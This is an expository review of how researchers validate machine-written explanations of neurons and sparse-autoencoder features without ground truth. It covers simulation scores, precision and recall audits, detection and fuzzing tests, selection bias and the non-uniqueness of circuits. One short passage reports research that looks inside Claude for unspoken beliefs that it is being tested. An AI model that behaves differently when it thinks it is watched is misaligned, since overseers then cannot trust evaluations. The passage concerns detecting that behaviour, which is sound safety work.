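# Validating Machine-Written Explanations of AI Models Without Ground Truth

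## What an explanation claims and why no ground truth exists

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain what goes on inside other AI models. Each explanation is a short English description of some part of a model, such as a neuron, a group of parts that carry out a task together, or the model's internal state at a single moment. OpenAI brought the approach to language models in 2023, when its researchers used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a smaller and older model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues report that the research group Transluce explained all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for about five cents per neuron. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns whole internal states of the company's Claude models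 into paragraphs of text.

Researchers have no ground truth for checking machine-written explanations of AI models, so they use substitute tests, such as whether a reader of the explanation can predict when a neuron will respond. How useful a test is depends on what the explanation claims and why there is no ground truth.

### Activations, neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that produces one number per token. It "activates" or "fires" on a token when its number for that token is high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each.

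Neurons are inconvenient units of explanation because many of them respond to several distinct concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that polysemanticity is widespread and that an explainer that looks at a neuron only once struggles to capture all its concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

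Researchers began using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find such directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to encode its input in a restricted form and reconstruct the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has a very large number of units, but only a few may be active at once. Training one on a model's activations produces a long list of directions, called features. Any given activation can be approximated by adding together a few of these features in the right amounts. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons. One feature on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such units, activates most strongly on "Kill" in *To Kill a Mockingbird* and on "Years" in *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The explainer model's explanation is that the feature picks out the openings of famous titles.

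SAEs do not remove the need for explanations, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few directions, whether or not those directions are readable. The features also have no names, so a person or a model still has to look at the texts on which each one is most active and work out what those texts have in common.

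A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph of neurons and connections, and formally defines a circuit as any part of that graph that contains at least one path from an input to an output. In work on language models, the components are usually larger than neurons. They include attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, the blocks that contain the neurons.

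### From example texts to one sentence

Most of the field uses some version of the method that OpenAI introduced. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes its three roles. The *subject model* is the one under study. The *explainer* is a model that reads texts together with the subject model's activations and writes a short explanation. The *scorer* is a model that makes predictions from the explanation, and researchers call it a *simulator* when it predicts the activations. In OpenAI's study, the subject model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the far larger GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer.

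To explain one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues ran the model over a large collection of chats and web pages and kept the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. In one, a user asks for a Python function for "upper confidence bound in rl". Another lists settings for Q-learning, a method for training agents by reward, and a third describes an algorithm that learns to steer a vehicle. The explainer received excerpts like these, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote several candidate descriptions. A simulator then used each candidate to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of new text. The winning description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few examples. It scored 0.83, while a human annotator's description of the same neuron scored 0.74.

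Those scores are correlations. Correlation measures how closely two series of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement, up to a change of scale. This simulation score is only one way to score an explanation. Two others are precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of texts activating the neuron that fit the explanation.

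*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week". The neuron fired on a sentence about a class held every Wednesday evening. It did not fire on a sentence about Thursday, which lowers the explanation's precision, and it fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which lowers its recall. Across 300 explanations that all had correlations of at least 0.8, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. An explanation can therefore have a high correlation and still be wrong for about a third of the texts it picks out.

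*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) notes that researchers who train a new SAE often use these scores to compare it with older ones, based on how highly a scorer rates the explanations of each SAE's features.

### Four kinds of claim

The explanation "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" describes the texts on which the neuron fires, but not what happens next. Explanations in this field make four kinds of claim. An *input claim* is about which inputs activate a component. An *output claim* is about what the component does to the model's output. A *mechanism claim* is about how several components compute something together. A *content claim* is about what information an internal state holds at one point in one text.

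An explanation can be right about which inputs activate a feature and wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but pushes the model's output towards the concept of war. An explainer that saw only those sentences would accurately describe the inputs by calling it a feature for competitive business text. Its inputs and outputs together show that it promotes "war" in contexts where people speak of trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who knew only about the inputs, and amplified the feature to get more writing about business, would get writing about war instead.

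The same researchers compared two descriptions of each of 100 SAE features, one based on activating texts and the other on the words that the feature's direction favours in the model's vocabulary. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they captured complementary aspects, for another 23% the vocabulary-based description named a broader concept than the text-based one, and for the remaining 13% there was no clear relation. The sample is small and people sorted the cases by hand, but it is enough to show that the output claim cannot simply be inferred from the input claim. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 with a simpler example. A neuron that fires on periods might be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences, and the explanation "fires on periods" fits both.

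A claim about a model's mechanism needs more support than a list of accurate labels. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers "Austin", and a feature associated with Texas becomes active in the process. One possible explanation is a two-step lookup, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Even if the label "Texas" is correct, this explanation could be false, because the model might have reached "Austin" by some other route. Šekrst and Geld recount an intervention that supports the two-step explanation. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

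A content claim covers one internal state in one text, whereas an input claim covers one component over all texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6. The model read the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a verbalizer, a model that turns an activation into text, described Claude's internal state at the line break. The description pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before Claude had written a word of the second line. This insight appears sound, but a few lines away the same description quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which is not in the prompt. A specific claim like this, with no support in the input or the activation, is a confabulation.

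An explanation can be correct about what a neuron encodes without showing whether the neuron affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. They audited high-scoring explanations and found no evidence that the neurons played a causal role in how GPT-2 handled the named concepts.

### Plausible and faithful

The reinforcement-learning description looks right, which is different from being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defined the terms that most later work uses for this distinction. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For instance, a system that learns from human-written explanations will produce text that resembles what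 a person would write but may not match the model's computation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since people will act on it.

Another of Transluce's neurons shows how judging explanations by plausibility can mislead a reader. Its top excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report with the status "NOTABUG", and an Italian sentence about black holes containing the word "stabilito". The explainer generated five descriptions. One of them, about stability, reliability and the quality of things, sounds like a concept a language model would have, but it scored 0.08. The description that scored 0.86 was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", so the neuron seems to respond mostly to spelling.

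The score of 0.86 does not fully establish faithfulness either. It supports the input claim on the texts tested but leaves open what the neuron is for. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

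### Why nobody holds the correct answer

Validation is difficult because researchers have no correct explanation to compare with the explainer's. They don't lack data, since with access to a model they can record every activation on any text and change any activation to see the effect.

One can ask the programmer of ordinary software what a component does, but nobody designed the components of a language model. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted text well, and the neurons acquired their roles in the process. Researchers sometimes plant a structure in a model so that they know the right explanation, but the models people want explained were not made this way. Components need not all match human concepts, and OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent concepts for which humans have no words.

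Even the list of things to explain is unsettled. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller SAEs give an incomplete list of a model's features, missing some that larger SAEs contain. The features of larger SAEs are often not indivisible, because they break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the list also varies between training runs.

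Even when the component is fixed, several descriptions may fit it. "Birds", "birdwatching" and "records of bird sightings" can all be fair descriptions of one feature at different levels of detail, so a test that accepted only one of them would be too strict. It is more worrying when explanations at the same level of detail contradict each other.

Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They enumerated its possible circuits and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The circuits had on average 535.8 ways each to read their neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, which gave about 45,500 explanations in all. The researchers then worked in the opposite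 direction, taking two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 placements in total. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations grew from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and it would be rash to apply the counts to a large language model. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once admitted fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns a great many things at once. Still, thousands of explanations passed a strict test in this experiment, so passing such a test does not show that an explanation is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces the problem in causal methods to overdetermination, meaning that a network can contain several mechanisms, each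 sufficient on its own to produce the behaviour. The analyst's choices then affect which one is found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices, all defensible, and concludes that circuit-level evidence does not survive the variation.

One response is to stop requiring that an explanation be unique. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation might be good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. That standard is reasonable for many purposes, but it is less satisfactory when an auditor relies on the explanation to learn *why* a model did something, since two explanations that predict the same behaviour in testing may make different predictions for untested inputs.

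Human experts' analyses can't supply the missing ground truth, because they are hypotheses too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, compared an AI agent's explanations with published human ones and investigated the disagreements. One published analysis had described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, as a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. If the researchers had treated the published label as ground truth, they would have marked the agent down for noticing that the label fit poorly.

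Without ground truth, some of the four kinds of claim are harder to test than others. Researchers can refute an input claim by finding texts on which the neuron doesn't respond as the claim predicts, and an output claim by amplifying the component and reading what the model writes. Mechanism claims are harder to test because different mechanisms can predict the same results in every experiment tried so far. Content claims are the hardest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer to look for cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. They could only construct inputs that should make such a belief more or less likely and check whether the explanations changed accordingly.

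## Predicting activations from the explanation

An input claim is a prediction about where a neuron will fire. One way to test it is to give the explanation to a reader who has never seen the neuron and ask them to guess its activation on every token of some new text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study described earlier, automated this test by using GPT-4 to guess the activations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

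### From texts to a correlation

The researchers first needed to find texts on which each neuron was active. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), they ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and kept the five with the highest activations for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 excerpts and the top 20, but the difference doesn't affect what follows.

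GPT-4, as the explainer, then read the excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote its short description. According to Zhang and Wang (2026) in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the researchers set negative activations to zero, rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 10 and rounded to whole numbers. Many neurons are silent on most tokens, so to avoid long runs of zeros, the researchers included only the non-zero entries for any neuron that fired on fewer than 20% of tokens.

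A simulator, again GPT-4, received the description and a new set of texts without the real activations. For each token, it predicted the activation as a number from 0 to 10. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers averaged the numbers 0 to 10, weighting each by its probability, instead of using only the simulator's best guess. For example, if the simulator gives 70% to "0" and 30% to "10", the predicted activation is 3.

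The last step was to correlate the predictions with the real activations. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks the average over all tokens, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

This is Pearson's correlation coefficient. The numerator is large when the real and predicted activations rise above their averages on the same tokens. The sums run over the pooled tokens of all the test texts. Doubling every prediction, or adding 2 to all of them, leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of high and low activations, but not their absolute size.

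The score depends on which texts are in the test. Five random excerpts would be the most representative choice, but a neuron that fires rarely may not fire in any of them. Every $a_i$ is then zero, which makes the denominator zero and the score undefined. If the neuron fires only once or twice, the score depends on a couple of tokens. OpenAI's researchers therefore also used a "top-and-random" test set, which combines five top-activating texts with five random ones. Zhang and Wang describe this as accepting some bias towards strong activations in exchange for less noise.

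Researchers later applied the same method to SAE features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which GPT-4 explains a feature from five of its 20 most activating fragments, and the explanation is tested on another five highly activating fragments and five random ones. The test fragments are new, but half of them come from the same high end of the feature's activation range as the fragments used to write the explanation.

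### Scores for GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring 0.8 or more, while Huang and colleagues, using the released data, counted about 1,700. Both counts are well under 1% of the neurons. Choi and colleagues give the study's average score as 0.151. Chen found an average of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. Chen also found that rules that don't use the explanation can beat GPT-4's simulator on the same data.

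Scores were lower in the later layers of GPT-2 XL and fell sharply for larger subject models. They rose slowly as the explainer became more capable. The researchers also raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, checking how the neuron responded to them, and revising the explanation. Human-written explanations still did better than GPT-4's, and humans were better simulators than GPT-4.

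A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator misapplied a good explanation, or that the neuron does something no short sentence can describe, and it is hard to tell which. One of OpenAI's experiments, which Atkinson and Feucht summarise, suggests the third cause. The researchers took random directions in the activation space of layer 10, had GPT-4 explain and simulate each one, and then rotated it so that its real activations matched the simulated ones more closely. After several rounds the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer, so GPT-4 could explain and simulate some directions there. The result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers were now adjusting the directions as well as the explanations.

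OpenAI's researchers checked that the correlation measured something worthwhile. It roughly tracked the results of ablation scoring, a more demanding test in which they put the simulated activations into the running model and looked at the change in its output. They were also concerned that an explanation might predict well in a way people could not follow, so they asked people to compare explanations. People preferred the ones with higher scores.

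### How an overly broad explanation passes

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", and the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'". The description is too broad. Here is what happens on a test text of eight words, counting each word as one token and using 1 for firing and 0 for silence:

| Token | Don't | stop | singing | until | the | next | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
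| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The averages are 1/8 and 2/8. The numerator is 0.75 and the denominator is about 1.15, so the correlation is about 0.65. If the ending were "until the next bus arrives", there would be no second "stop", the predictions would match the activations on every token, and the same explanation would score 1.0.

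Even when a test set of realistic size contains a counterexample, the correlation drops only slightly. If the set has ten texts of 64 tokens each (640 tokens in total), the feature fires once in each of the five top texts, and a single "bus stop" appears among the random ones, the correlation is still 0.91.

The example comes from a real case. The author statement of Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. A later OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), describes the neuron as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" and reports that an explanation covering every "stop" scores highly.

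Huang and colleagues worked out how often a test of this kind would expose such an error. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The five top-activating texts will not show this except by luck, because the researchers picked them for containing "2000". That leaves the five random texts. If a share $p$ of all texts contains "2001", a random text lacks it with probability $1-p$, and all five lack it with probability $(1-p)^5$. The chance that at least one of them contains a counterexample is therefore

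$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so about 199 tests out of 200 include no case where the explanation is wrong.

Adding random texts helps only slowly. A 95% chance of finding at least one counterexample would take about 3,000 texts, and the simulator would have to predict an activation for every token in each. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" when GPT-4 is the simulator. The paper also predicts that the problem will get worse as SAEs grow, because their features become rarer and more specific. That seems right, since a feature for one particular use of a word leaves all the other uses as potential false positives, and each of those may be rare.

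### An audit of high-scoring explanations

Writing the missing counterexamples takes much less effort than waiting for them to appear. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron fires where it should. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron did fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

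The average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier come from this audit. The average F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, was 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the explanations did carry information about their own neurons. But many failed on ordinary examples. A neuron with the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, which GPT-4 had described as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

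F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so within this group a higher simulation score did not indicate a better explanation. I would not generalize this to the other 99% of neurons, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and two measures that agree well over their full range can look unrelated over a narrow part of it.

Huang and colleagues' audit is also stricter than the original test, because it counts any activation above zero as firing, although the explainer saw only the neuron's strongest activations. This explains an apparent conflict with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which criticises the simulation score for favouring recall. An explanation can cover nearly all of a neuron's peaks, which is what the simulation score measures, and still miss half of the places where the neuron is active at all. Precision on ordinary text could be higher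 than the audit found, because a list of 20 examples gives unusual ones the same weight as common ones.

Many explanations are vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. A simulator can predict a middling activation on a question mark, so a vague explanation may lose little in correlation. Zhang and Wang point out that a neuron with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a neuron with one, provided the explanation lists all five. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a neuron or feature stands for a single concept.

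### Trained explainers and simulators

OpenAI prompted general-purpose models to act as the explainer and simulator, but the prompt format was awkward. Lee and colleagues instead gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Their format used less than half as many tokens as OpenAI's. It also raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

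Choi and colleagues at Transluce went further and trained both models specifically for this task. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator, to take a description and a text and directly output the activation on each token. They trained it in two stages because they did not yet have accurate descriptions to train on. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,000 neurons, used it to rank descriptions of another 2,000, and trained the second simulator on the highest-ranked ones.

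They improved the explainer with best-of-*k* selection, which generates *k* candidate descriptions, scores them all, and keeps the best. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned it on the top-scoring ones. The improved explainer then wrote 25 candidates for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they added the highest-scoring one to the database. The test set was still mostly top-activating text, with 20 top excerpts and five random ones.

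On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the authors, chosen because their descriptions scored higher than those of three colleagues. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the machine had 25 attempts.

The simulator had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, which may have given the machine another advantage. The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as an untrained simulator, and the scores dropped to 0.38 and 0.34. The machine kept its lead, which is somewhat reassuring. But the same descriptions lost more than a third of their score when the simulator changed, so a simulation score of 0.6 means little unless one knows which simulator produced it.

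### How selection inflates the score

Choosing the highest-scoring explanation favors candidates whose scores were raised by chance, so the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose 25 explanations each have a true score of 0.50, and the choice of test texts adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest measured score will be about 0.60 on average. In practice the candidates share their test texts, so their errors tend to be positively correlated and the inflation is smaller.

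The remedy is to select descriptions using one set of texts and report their scores on another. Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons and found that scores fell by only 0.04 on average. They also used new texts to score both sides in their comparison with the human expert. For the full set of neurons, they reported scores from the selection texts. Rescoring just the selected descriptions would have taken 116 hours of GPU time, on top of the 2,891 hours they had already used for simulation.

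Testing on fresh texts does not remove every kind of inflation. A simulator may have learned to associate certain phrasings with certain activation patterns when no human reader would. A description that benefits from this will also benefit on fresh texts, and choosing the best of 25 candidates will tend to favor it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could give higher scores to descriptions that people find less interpretable. Scoring the winners with a different simulator, as they did for the human comparison, is a partial check.

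Selecting neurons by their scores can similarly distort a comparison. Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. With GPT-4 as the explainer, OpenAI's original prompt scored slightly higher than their own plain-text format, 0.228 against 0.225. They attributed this to bias, because the neurons had been selected using explanations written with the original prompt. On randomly chosen neurons, the plain-text format scored slightly higher, 0.124 against 0.121. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error, so the results illustrate how selection could bias a comparison but don't prove that it did here.

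More recent methods search more extensively for high-scoring explanations. *NeuronScope* splits a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and rewrites the explanation of each one for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier explanations with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and the method keeps the best one. This raised average scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 across three subject models. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the unrefined explanations did not go through this search and the paper defines its score on a validation split, the kind of data that guides the rewriting.

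### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use simulation, usually with a cheaper simulator than GPT-4. *NeuronScope* uses a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calculates the Pearson score separately for image and text tokens in models that process both.

For models that only process images, simulation now takes little enough compute to ease the problem of rare counterexamples. *LINE* (2026) follows a method that uses SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, as the simulator. SigLIP produces only one number per image, so the researchers can score an explanation on an entire validation set. An error that affects one image in a thousand would almost certainly be missing from a sample of five but would appear many times in a set of tens of thousands.

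Small samples remain a serious weakness with language models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured whether SAE features keep their simulation scores when the test conditions change. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Rewording the explanations made little difference, and the correlation was 0.86 for features of Pythia-160M and 0.93 for those of Apertus-8B, a larger open model. But when they drew a new random set of activating examples, the correlations were effectively zero (−0.02 and −0.05), so a feature's score on one draw gave no indication of its score on the next.

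Average scores over many features were much steadier. Simulation may therefore still work for describing a large group of features, but a single feature's score from one draw is weak evidence about that feature. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws before interpreting differences in scores, which multiplies the computation needed for a method that already required a lot of it.

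Full simulation became less common mainly because of its cost. The simulator must make a prediction for every token, and the original method also needs the probabilities behind each prediction, which are not available for many commercial models. Lee and colleagues therefore could not use GPT-4 as their simulator and used a version of GPT-3.5 instead. SAEs then increased the number of units to explain from hundreds of thousands to millions. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own.

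Detection and fuzzing are faster and use fewer tokens than simulation, mostly because the scorer only judges whether a text, or a marked token, fits the explanation. Zhang and Wang list about 24,000 prompt tokens and 74 seconds for simulating five examples, compared with under 800 tokens and about four seconds for the simpler judgements. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs from 2025, adopted detection for its interpretability score. Scores from the simpler methods have a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the two approaches often agree on which explanations are good, but a feature can score well on one and poorly on the other.

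## Sorting examples and generating new ones

An explanation can identify the texts that activate a feature without predicting how strongly the feature fires on each token. EleutherAI built its cheaper tests on this idea in 2024, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed them further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

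### Four sorting tests

In *detection*, the scorer reads the explanation and five short texts in random order. It should return 1 for each text that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't. For an explanation about the "tight end" position in American football, a text about a Patriots tight end should get a 1 and a text about a defensive end should get a 0. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, with ten activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives about 0.5.

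*Fuzzing* tests an explanation on tokens instead of whole texts. Each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer returns 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. EleutherAI created the incorrect items by taking activating texts and marking random tokens on which the feature was inactive. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), half the items have correct marks, a quarter are activating texts with wrong marks, and a quarter are non-activating texts with random marks.

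*Surprisal scoring* doesn't ask the scorer a question. A language model gives a probability to any text it reads, and a relevant description should make that text more probable. For a text $x$ and an explanation $z$, the researchers compute

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". *Embedding scoring* uses a small model that turns texts into vectors, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Here $s(x)$ is the similarity between the explanation's vector and the text's.

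Surprisal and embedding scoring both give each text a number, so the researchers measure how well the numbers separate the set $A$ of activating texts from the set $N$ of non-activating ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|N|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{n \in N} \mathbf{1}[s(a) > s(n)]$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random activating text gets a higher number than a random non-activating one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

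Paulo and colleagues compared the four tests against simulation on 800 explanations. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts. The table gives the rank correlations and the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every test except the embedding test.

| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost |
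|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | – |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 |

Fuzzing scores agree with simulation scores because both methods depend on finding the right token. Detection scores agree with simulation scores much less, but they match human ratings about as well as simulation scores do, so the disagreement is not a sign that detection is worse.

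Disagreements between the scores can help locate what is wrong with an explanation. One feature fires on "is" in phrases like "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation described linking verbs that introduce further information about a subject, usually in formal or descriptive writing, and scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer correctly accepted "is" when it was marked, but without the marks it couldn't tell which of the many texts with linking verbs would activate the feature. Another explanation, about URLs containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to work out which parts of the URL the feature fires on, whereas in fuzzing the marks had already narrowed the choice.

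Fuzzing scores are also less reliable. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded explanations, stable differences between features accounted for 82% and 93% of the variation in detection scores in their two subject models, but only 24% and 27% for fuzzing. Chen found that simple rules using only the marks beat model scorers on fuzzing items. But detection has the same weakness as simulation when the texts change. With a new random draw of activating examples, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% and 7% of the variation in detection scores.

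Yes-or-no answers also ignore how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang tested this with 80 artificial features, pairing each feature's correct explanation with one that reversed which of two texts activated it more. Detection picked the correct explanation about 42 percentage points less often than a method sensitive to strength. This hardly matters for a feature that is either on or off, but it does matter if an auditor wants to know what a feature responds to most.

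### What the negative examples test

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that most faulty explanations are either too generic or too specific. "Animals" is too generic for a neuron that fires only on dogs, and "black cat" is too specific for one that fires on all cats.

Detection can expose explanations that are too specific, provided the activating texts cover the feature's whole range of activations. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature activates most strongly on the word "buffer". An explainer given only those texts described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given examples from the whole range, the explainer also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

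Detection exposes an explanation that is too generic only if some of the negative examples also fit the explanation. For example, suppose the "don't stop" feature is explained as "the word 'stop'". If all 100 activating texts contain "stop" and none of the 100 random texts do, the scorer classifies every text correctly and the explanation scores 1.0. If the negatives are instead 100 texts about bus stops, the scorer marks all 200 texts as activating and the same explanation scores 0.5.

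Some very vague explanations score well when the negatives are random. In *Kronecker Factorization*, a feature that fires on words such as "said" and "statement" received the explanation "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Nearly all texts contain a prepositional phrase, but the explanation scored 0.84 on detection.

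Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how scores change when the negatives are texts that activate another feature with a similar direction but not the feature itself. For random features from eight subject models, the average AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 with random negatives, and between 0.64 and 0.71 with these harder ones.

The harder negatives also removed Gemma-2-9B's lead over GPT-2. With random negatives, features from Gemma-2-9B scored 0.833 and those from GPT-2 scored 0.753. With the harder negatives, the scores were 0.675 and 0.677. The lead also disappeared when the explainer and scorer swapped roles. The lead with random negatives is therefore not enough to show that Gemma-2-9B's features are better explained. The harder-negative scores don't prove that the two sets of explanations are equally good either, because some SAEs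 have closer neighbours than others, which may make the test harder for some models.

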